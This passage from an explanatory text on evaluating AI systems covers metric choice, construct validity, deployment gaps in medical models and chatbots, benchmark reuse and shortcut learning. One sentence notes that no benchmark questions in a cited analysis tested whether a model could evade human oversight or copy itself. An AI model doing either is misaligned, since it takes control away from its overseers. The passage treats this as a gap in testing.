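A metric can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. If the metric gives credit only when every step is right, the expected score is p²⁰:

| Success rate per step | Average number of wrong steps | Answers that are entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
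| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Strict scoring of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle made a small error rate per move look like a collapse in performance.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability of language models "emergent" if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores had stayed close to zero as models grew, then risen sharply. Researchers could not have predicted the rise from the scores of smaller models. If such jumps were common, developers might not know what a larger model could do until they had built it.

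In their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the sudden jumps in ability reported as language models grow came from the researchers' choice of metric. In their account, a model's chance of getting each token right improves smoothly with size, but a metric that requires a whole sequence to be right hides the early gains. When they rescored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family by counting wrong tokens, the curves became much smoother. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two metrics that gave no partial credit. They also produced similar jumps in image models by scoring them with a harsh enough metric.

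A metric that counts only fully correct answers can hide partial ability, especially on a small test. A model that gets 80% of steps right should solve about one 20-step problem in 87. On a test of 100 such problems, it has a 31% chance of solving none, and a reader might conclude that it lacks the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues found that some small models that had seemed unable to do arithmetic scored above chance on a larger test.

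Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact matching could make gradual gains look like emergence. Wei replied to the new paper that the exact answer is often what people want, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues offered evidence that metrics don't explain every jump. They plotted scores against how well models predicted text in training, rather than against model size. On several benchmarks, models performed at chance until their prediction error fell below a certain threshold, even under metrics that gave partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues had claimed only that many reported emergent abilities might be products of the metric, not that such abilities were impossible.

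Much of the disagreement depends on what the score is for. The rise from 1% to 82% is real, and it matters more than the smooth curve of per-step success to someone who needs all 20 steps to be right. The success rate per step is more informative for forecasting the next model, but a smooth curve found after the fact is little help unless forecasters know beforehand which measure to follow and how the steps combine.

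### Does the test cover the ability it names?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, cite the dispute over emergence as a reason to examine construct validity more carefully. Nobody can observe "reasoning" or "safety" directly, so a benchmark's designers need evidence that its score reflects the ability. Psychologists distinguish several kinds of evidence, which the table applies to an imaginary benchmark of mathematical reasoning:

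| Kind of validity | What the evidence shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The test looks relevant | Mathematicians agree that the problems involve reasoning |
| Content | The tasks cover all the important parts of the ability | The test includes geometry and proofs as well as arithmetic |
| Ecological | The tasks resemble real situations | The problems come from engineers' work |
| Predictive | Scores predict later performance | Models with higher scores later make fewer mistakes in that work |
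| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same ability | Models rank similarly on another reasoning test |
| Discriminant | Scores don't simply follow tests of other abilities | The ranking differs from that on a reading test |

Psychologists also speak of criterion validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) defines as agreement with an outside measure of the ability, such as performance in real use. Predictive validity is criterion validity where the outside measure comes later.

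As an example of poor content coverage, Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself, so a high average score on these benchmarks would provide no information about those two risks.

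A model can also pass a task without having the ability the task is meant to test. In a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents, which Caban also cites, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flawed tasks.

An imperfect metric may still rank models well. About 20% of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label, but there is good evidence from other tests that its rankings are sound. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a 2019 study in which 16 ImageNet models kept nearly the same order on other image-classification tasks. Six well-known learning methods also showed similar gains when researchers trained them on ImageNot, an alternative dataset. However, the advantages of better models shrank when experts allowed several correct labels per picture. Rankings are likely to hold when the better models are better at nearly everything,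 but are more fragile when models trade one kind of success for another, as models A and B do with misses and false alarms.

Low scores also need careful interpretation. In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, researchers submitted 160 models to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as school grades, from surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades. Some researchers asked whether such outcomes are fundamentally unpredictable. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, concluding that they are would require evidence that the models were varied enough, that there were enough data, and that the surveys had measured the relevant facts about people's lives.

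### A review of 445 benchmarks

To see how often benchmark designers provide evidence of validity, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models.

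Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, so about 59% of the papers had either no definition or a contested one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% used only questions from data that was easy to obtain. Such questions can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, students can't use calculators in the AIME mathematics competition, so the question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A high score would not show that a model can handle larger numbers.

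Exact matching was the most common scoring method, used alone in 40.7% of benchmarks and with other methods in another 40.6%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most of these papers could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance. Of the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared the benchmark with others of the same kind, and 32.4% compared models with people.

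These figures describe what designers reported, and a benchmark can measure an ability well even if its paper doesn't argue that it does. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites the review but goes further, concluding that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack validity or evidence of it. Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly every paper, but they did not test whether the scores predicted anything outside the benchmark.

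Bean and colleagues propose an eight-part checklist as a remedy. Designers should define the ability they want to measure, say what they have left out, and check whether anything else affects the score, such as strict rules about answer format. They should choose questions that represent the whole task, explain the limits of any reused data, and hold some questions back in case others leak. They should also report uncertainty, study the models' errors, and justify the link between the task and the ability. Bean and colleagues suggest that designers publish the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every item skipped.

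Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Its creators defined the task clearly, wrote new questions and reported results over several runs. They did not analyse the models' errors, and later tests with similar new questions produced much lower scores, probably because the original questions had appeared in the models' training data. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so readers can't tell from a wrong answer which skill was missing. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics but see less support for using it to measure logical reasoning in general.

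The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out newer benchmarks and those that companies release without peer review. It also counts an obscure benchmark as heavily as a famous one. The percentages therefore describe academic practice, not the tests reported in most product announcements. Most papers had only one main reviewer. When a second person reviewed 46 of them, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that even experts often disagree about whether a definition is contested or a task is realistic.

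## What happens when tested systems are put to use

A benchmark can measure the right ability and still poorly predict how well a system will perform in real use, because testers choose the cases and control the conditions. In deployment, the cases may differ, people may change what the system receives and what happens to its output, and the job may include parts that nobody tested.

### Hospitals that differ from the test

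Researchers call it distribution shift when the cases a model meets in use differ from those it was trained or tested on. In the simplest kind, only the mix of cases changes. Suppose a model catches 80% of the infections that begin before patients arrive at a hospital and 40% of those that begin on the ward. Then

share caught = Σ (group's share of all cases × share caught in that group)

If 70% of infections begin before arrival, the model catches 68% of all infections. In a hospital where only 40% begin before arrival, it catches 56%. Developers who know the new mix can calculate this drop in advance, unless the share of infections the model catches within each group also changes, for instance because the second hospital runs its blood tests later.

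The best-known example is a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors have to recognise early. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model but not given antibiotics in time by their doctors.

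Differences between the patients explain only part of this gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and excluded scores the model gave after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on a definition that meant little to hospitals or patients. A model can do well by Epic's definition if it detects that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which doesn't help the doctor. Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, much as the study of high blood pressure used the drugs that treat it.

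The performance of Epic's sepsis model varies between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the model and found an average AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside results ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

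Epic's figures were not always too high. Patel and colleagues found an AUC of 0.79 for its model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, close to the 0.80 in Epic's own tests. For its end-of-life model they found 0.76, compared with Epic's 0.89, but two of the three studies they drew on covered only cancer patients. The third covered people aged 65 or older and found an AUC of 0.82.

### The revised sepsis model

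The 2021 result no longer describes what many hospitals use. Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it learns from each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, setting the alert threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of the cases:

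| Health system | AUC | Sepsis that began in the emergency department | Alert threshold (0 to 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 39% | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 44% | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 72% | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 60% | 35 | 20% | 20% |

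Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, so its figures were largely accurate this time. The first version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

The model did better at sites where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, probably because sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay is harder to predict. The sites also needed different thresholds. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Even with a locally chosen threshold, at least 74% of flagged patients at every site did not have sepsis.

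The model can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan, that left 70% of sepsis cases, and catching 60% of those means catching about 42% of all cases. The study also did not test whether the alerts save lives.

An alert can change the data used to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors had ordered certain cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them, its prediction is more likely to be counted as correct. The effect was probably small in this study, because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version and their sepsis rates did not change.

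### People using medical chatbots

People affect the result even more when they have to describe the case themselves. In February 2026, Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, and colleagues published a randomised trial of medical chatbots in *Nature Medicine*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each about a person with a particular condition. The 1,298 participants, all members of the public, had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as staying at home or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a method of their own choice. Most people in the last group used a search engine.

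When the models received the full scenarios directly, they identified the condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56% of the time. Participants who used the same models identified the condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that participants who used search engines identified the condition more than 40% of the time, significantly more often than those who used the models.

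Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to find where the 61 points were lost:

| Who gives the answer | Correct condition |
|---|---|
| Model, after reading the doctors' full description | 95% |
| Model, after reading a single message from a layperson | 83% |
| Model, in a conversation with a layperson | 64% |
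| Participant, after the conversation | 34% |

About half the loss happened before the model answered. People tended to supply information a little at a time, and small differences in wording could matter a great deal. Two participants described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. One reported having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised getting medical help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room.

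The remaining 30 points were lost between the model's answer and the participant's. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis. Raman and colleagues argue that a better benchmark, with laypeople's messages and longer conversations, could reveal the first 31 points of the loss, but only an experiment with people can reveal the rest. They warn that the split between the first two steps depends on the order of the steps, and that other trials may divide the loss differently.

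Professionals can also fail to turn good advice into better decisions. Raman and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Jason Abaluck and others in which a language model led health workers to reconsider their diagnoses and choice of tests for conditions such as malaria. Reviewers preferred the notes written with the model's help, but the workers became no better at testing the patients who needed it. This would have counted as a success on a benchmark based on note quality.

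### What has changed since the trial

The models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and a later experiment suggests that better design can prevent part of the loss. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to discuss their own symptoms with one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as most do. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and their accuracy was 27.6% higher on average. Two of these four asked standard medical questions and two chose their own, but the difference in accuracy between the pairs could be due to chance.

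Breda and colleagues, who work for Google, counted a chatbot as right if its five suggestions included the diagnosis that a health professional had given the user. Only 1,228 users reported such a diagnosis. Clinicians who read the same conversations did worse than the chatbots, but they couldn't ask questions of their own. The study also didn't measure what users believed or did after the chatbots reached their conclusions. Its result therefore concerns the information people give a model and doesn't address the 30 points lost after the model answers.

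Researchers have tested newer products mainly without users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) evaluates the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Given 60 written cases in 16 variations, the service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases of a dangerous complication of diabetes it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice tended to be less urgent when the description said that friends or family had played down the symptoms.

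The format of the test may explain some of these failures. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), an expanded replication of that test, concludes that the measured failures depend on the format as well as on the model. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tested models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on a patient's first message, with and without a short extra instruction, and presents the result only as a demonstration. None of these three studies measured what people do with a newer model's advice, so they can't show whether the gap found in Oxford has narrowed. The 34.5% comes from three older models, so it isn't an estimate for current ones.

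### Code that passes the tests but not the review

A test may also cover only part of a job. A change to an open-source project has to work, but the maintainers also have to be able to read it, fit it in with the rest of the code and look after it for years. Besides having unfair tests and leaked answers, SWE-bench Verified checks only whether the change works.

For METR's 2026 study of this gap, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes as if deciding whether to accept them. The fixes came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the approval rate for AI fixes by 0.68. A model with 34% approval would therefore score 50%.

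After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not solve the problem. METR does not present this as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had only one attempt, while human programmers usually get comments and revise their work. The exact share is uncertain because there were only four reviewers, from three projects.

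Newer benchmarks are meant to test more of the job. On October 27, 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI-written code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In Anthropic's comparison the following month, its own Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%. That score can't be compared directly with METR's result because the tasks and grading differ. But it does show that the best models still had plenty of room to improve on this measure at a time when they had little left on older programming tests.

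### Do AI tools make programmers faster?

A model can write acceptable code and still save no time, if programmers spend longer instructing it and checking its work than they would have spent writing the code. METR tested this from February to June 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

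The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (plausible range 2% to 39%). They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent a lot of time on code they did not use. They also knew their projects very well, so the AI had less to add.

This result soon went out of date. METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and reported results for more than 800 tasks in February 2026. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range of 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took about 4% less, with a range of 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include the possibility that AI made no difference.

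METR believes these figures underestimate the benefit. By then, many developers refused to take part or held back tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for three of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other seven. If the developer withholds those three, the experiment will show no benefit. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but considered its data too weak to say by how much, and decided to redesign the experiment. Both sets of results predate the models of late 2026. The 19% slowdown is still good evidence that programmers can misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

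### Rankings that hold when scores do not

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, lists the usual complaints about them, including that they invite gaming and that their results don't transfer to the real world. He writes that "all of this is true" but argues that critics judge benchmarks by the wrong standard. A benchmark's accuracy figures rarely carry over even to similar data, but its ranking of models often carries over to very different data. Researchers deciding which method to develop further mainly need the ranking.

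The experiment by Recht and colleagues, who rebuilt the ImageNet test set in 2019, supports both halves of this claim. They collected 10,000 new pictures from the same website and had people check the labels in much the same way. Their paper divides the extra error on the new pictures into three parts. With R̂ again standing for the test error and R for the expected error,

R̂(new) − R̂(old) = [R(old) − R̂(old)] + [R(new) − R(old)] + [R̂(new) − R(new)]

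The first bracket is the loss from tuning models to the old test set, the second is the loss from distribution shift, and the third is chance in the choice of new pictures. Chance can't explain a loss of 11 to 14 points, because the standard error on 10,000 pictures is less than half a point.

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If researchers had tuned their models to the old pictures, the later models should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they used only pictures whose labels nearly everyone had agreed on, most of the drop in accuracy disappeared.

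In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced much of the remaining loss to how Recht and colleagues had chosen the new pictures. Recht's team had matched old and new pictures by how many people agreed with the label, but had asked only a few people about each picture, so some new pictures looked easier than they were. Engstrom and colleagues estimated that correcting for this would reduce the average loss from 11.7 points to 3.6.

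ImageNot is a more severe test of the ranking. Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt designed it to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ as much as possible. Its categories are different, and its pictures and labels come from noisy web data that nobody checked by hand. Salaudeen and Hardt trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years from scratch on ImageNot, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in only ten categories, also largely agree with those on ImageNet.

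### Why reused test sets lasted so well

Statisticians advise researchers to use a test set only once. Machine-learning researchers instead put their test sets online and tested models on them thousands of times. In theory, this reuse could have made the scores useless for predicting performance on new cases. Suppose a contestant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses for 10,000 yes-or-no labels, reverses every set that scores below 50%, and then takes the majority answer for each label. The combined answers would score about 60% on the test set but would still be right only half the time on new cases.

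How much reuse can distort a score depends on how many different models the feedback could have led to. If there are H possible models and n test cases, then with high probability no score is off by more than about

√(ln H / 2n)

If 10,000 models are chosen in advance and tested on ImageNet's 50,000 public test pictures, the limit on how far chance is likely to move any model's score from its true accuracy is about 1 point. But if researchers learn after each test whether to change course, 10,000 tests allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of decisions, and the limit rises to about 26 points.

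*The Ladder* (Avrim Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed that a leaderboard is much safer if it reveals a new score only when a model clearly beats the record. Researchers do something similar when they build on record-setting models and ignore the rest. If only 30 of the 10,000 tests set a record, there are far fewer possible paths, and the limit drops to about 5 points. This is still only an upper limit, and researchers also see scores that don't set records.

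Hardt and other researchers also pointed out in 2019 that successful models tend to make the same mistakes. Testing a model that nearly always agrees with an earlier one reveals little new about the test set, so testing 10,000 similar models reduces the test set's reliability less than testing 10,000 different ones. Another 2019 study that Hardt co-wrote looked at more than 100 contests on the website Kaggle, where contestants saw their scores on one test set many times but their final scores came from another. The study found little sign that the repeated feedback had inflated scores on the first test set.

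These arguments explain why heavy reuse need not ruin a test, but they don't guarantee that it won't. Contestants can still deliberately exploit the feedback. Hardt himself writes that the field got away with neglecting the theory of benchmarks "mostly by sheer luck".

### Choosing a model or deciding whether to use one

The second version of Epic's sepsis model outperformed the first at all four health systems, although each version's AUC varied a lot between them. A fifth hospital that had to use one of the two could reasonably choose the second without running its own trial. But the ranking isn't enough to decide whether to use either. For that, the hospital needs to know how many cases the model would detect among its own patients, how many false alarms its staff could handle, and whether the alerts improve treatment. These questions require actual figures rather than a ranking, and the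 right balance between missed cases and false alarms also depends on how serious each is.

Rankings are also less reliable when the choice is between different kinds of system. In the Oxford trial, the models identified 95% of the conditions on their own, but people did better with a search engine than with the models. ImageNot replaced the pictures but still tested the models without users, so its result can't show that a ranking will hold when people have to describe the problem and act on the answer.

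### Language models with unknown training data

Hardt doubts that the stable rankings of the ImageNet years extend to language models. In the ImageNot experiment, every network was trained on the same pictures, so differences in their scores came from the networks themselves. Companies train language models on different collections of text, which outsiders usually can't inspect. One model may rank higher only because it was trained more on similar questions, even if the test itself wasn't in its training data. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who has prepared better for the exam.

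Hardt proposes training every model a little further on the same examples of a task before testing it. In 2024 Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt tried this on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Newer models had seemed better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. After the extra training, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared.

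When a leaderboard combines many tasks into one ranking, the order of two models can also depend on which other models are included. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank on three tasks. Model A comes first on two and second on the third, and B does the reverse, so A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two new models join that do poorly on the first two tasks but score between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that task and its average becomes 2, so B takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, adding weak models can reorder the leaders on popular benchmarks in this way. The more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive the ranking is to such irrelevant changes.

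Some direct evidence suggests that language-model rankings carry over poorly to office work. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested 35 model configurations on tasks such as searching files and querying databases. Newer models in the Llama and Qwen families did not always beat older ones, although they scored higher on the usual benchmarks. This is weak evidence against rankings in general, because Roig's benchmark has only 19 types of question, Roig works for the company that created it, and nearly all the models tested had downloadable weights.

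Equal practice also doesn't produce the right ranking for every purpose. Outsiders often can't train a company's best model further, and a buyer who will use the model as sold doesn't benefit from what it might have learned with more practice. The buyer has good reason to choose a model that is already better prepared for their kind of work, but the same preparation makes the comparison misleading for a researcher who wants to know which way of building models is better.

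## What a high score shows about what a model has learned

A score only counts right answers, and very different rules can give the same answers on one test. This may not matter to a buyer who only needs right answers, but it matters for the many claims about what a model has learned, such as that it recognises animals, understands text or reasons.

### Cows on grass

Suppose developers train two models to tell cows from camels and test them on 1,000 photographs, half showing cows on grass and half showing camels on sand. One model has learned the animals' shapes. The other answers "cow" whenever it detects grass and "camel" otherwise. Both score 100%, so their scores don't show that they have learned different rules. Given a photograph of a cow on sand, the first model would answer "cow" and the second "camel".

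A larger test from the same source barely helps. If one cow in 100 stands on sand, the test will contain about five such cows, and the grass rule will still score 99.5%. The same model would miss every cow on a seaside farm where they all stand on sand.

A shortcut is a pattern that lets a model answer a test correctly without the ability the test was meant to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with pictures of stars and moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A network could tell them apart by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended rule. The network learned position, and did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear in other places.

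Real classifiers have similar trouble with backgrounds. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed a commercial program a photograph of cattle on a beach, and its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. They then trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at ten sites. Its error was 19% on other days at those sites and 41% at nine new sites with a similar mix of species. Cropping the pictures to the animal, which removed most of the background, cut the errors to 8% and 20%. The error still more than doubled at new sites, so other differences, such as lighting and camera angle, probably matter too.

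### Reading comprehension from a single sentence

Researchers can also look for shortcuts by reading the test questions. Chen, Bolton and Manning did this in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (2016), which studied a benchmark that DeepMind built from more than a million news summaries. Each question was a summary sentence with one name missing, and the model had to find the name in the article. DeepMind replaced all names with codes so that models could not rely on general knowledge.

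Chen and colleagues sorted 100 random questions from the CNN part by what a reader would need to do, then checked how two of their own systems had answered them:

| What the question requires | Questions | Simple classifier right | Neural network right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching nearly identical words | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase of one sentence | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Using a partial clue, such as a shared word | 19 | 14 | 17 |
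| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty, because the software had mislinked names | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 2 | 1 |

A single sentence was enough to answer 73 of the questions, and only two required several. The network got 74 right, including 69 of the 73 single-sentence questions. A model that could not combine sentences would lose only about two points. The sample is small, but even allowing for sampling error, questions that need several sentences probably make up no more than 7% of the benchmark.

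The score reflected a real language skill, since the network was good at recognising paraphrases. But "reading comprehension" suggests much more. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that the phrase once referred to a grand challenge of AI and now refers to making accurate predictions on particular datasets, and that this change in meaning can hide a lack of progress on the original problem.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

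A medical model can score well by recognising where an image came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

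Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai one above every NIH one, would give an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily do this, because a second network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital, was right more than 99.9% of the time. The pneumonia model's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. A doctor already knows which hospital the patient is in, so the AUCs within each hospital are the relevant ones.

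Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by drawing 10,000 patients from each hospital and changing only how common pneumonia was. When it was equally common in both groups, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When it was roughly ten times as common in one group as in the other, the model's score rose on its own test set but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the model used the hospital as a shortcut, although other differences between the hospitals may have contributed. The 0.815 is also imprecise (plausible range 0.745 to 0.885), because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

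### Fifty models with the same score

In the X-ray study, using the shortcut improved the test score, so training favoured it. Ink marks can have the same effect in pictures of skin, because doctors draw them around growths they suspect are cancerous. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem, in which a better rule would score just as well but nothing in training makes the model learn it.

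A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with practically the same expected error. When these models behave differently outside the test, which behaviour the developers get depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet and changed only the seed. They then ran all 50 models on stress tests, which check how a model behaves under particular changes. Most of these used the ordinary test pictures with heavy distortion, while ObjectNet contains new photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. They repeated the experiment with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first learned from 300 million other pictures. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

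| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The best and worst of 50 ResNet models would typically differ by about half a point on ordinary pictures, but by about 11 points on pixelated ones. With 50,000 test pictures, the standard error of each pixelated score is only about 0.2 points, so luck in the choice of pictures cannot explain the spread. Developers could not have used ordinary scores to pick the models that handle distortion best, because those scores showed no clear relation to scores on distorted pictures. The larger network did better on every test, but scores on pictures with altered contrast varied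 even more among its copies than among ResNet's. The seed mattered much less for pictures with altered brightness, so its importance depends on which behaviour a user needs.

Language models with nearly the same test score can perform very differently on other examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of a model based on BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the words match but the second sentence does not follow. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would score 50%, so even the best copy had only a limited ability to tell who visited whom. According to *Understanding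 the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful copies used sentence structure, while the others did something close to comparing lists of words.

A developer who needs a certain behaviour therefore has to test for it directly. But if equally accurate models differ in how well they withstand changes, developers may be able to get a sturdier model without giving up accuracy.

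### Exams designed for people

Companies often report how their language models score on school, university and professional exams. Examiners can test people with a few dozen questions because they know a lot about how people learn. Someone who can answer a question about an obscure court case has probably spent years studying law and can do many other things that lawyers do. A language model may answer the same question because the case was in its training data.

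Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. If the monitor shows zero, nobody concludes that the robot is dead. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population and often describe the answer to question i as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

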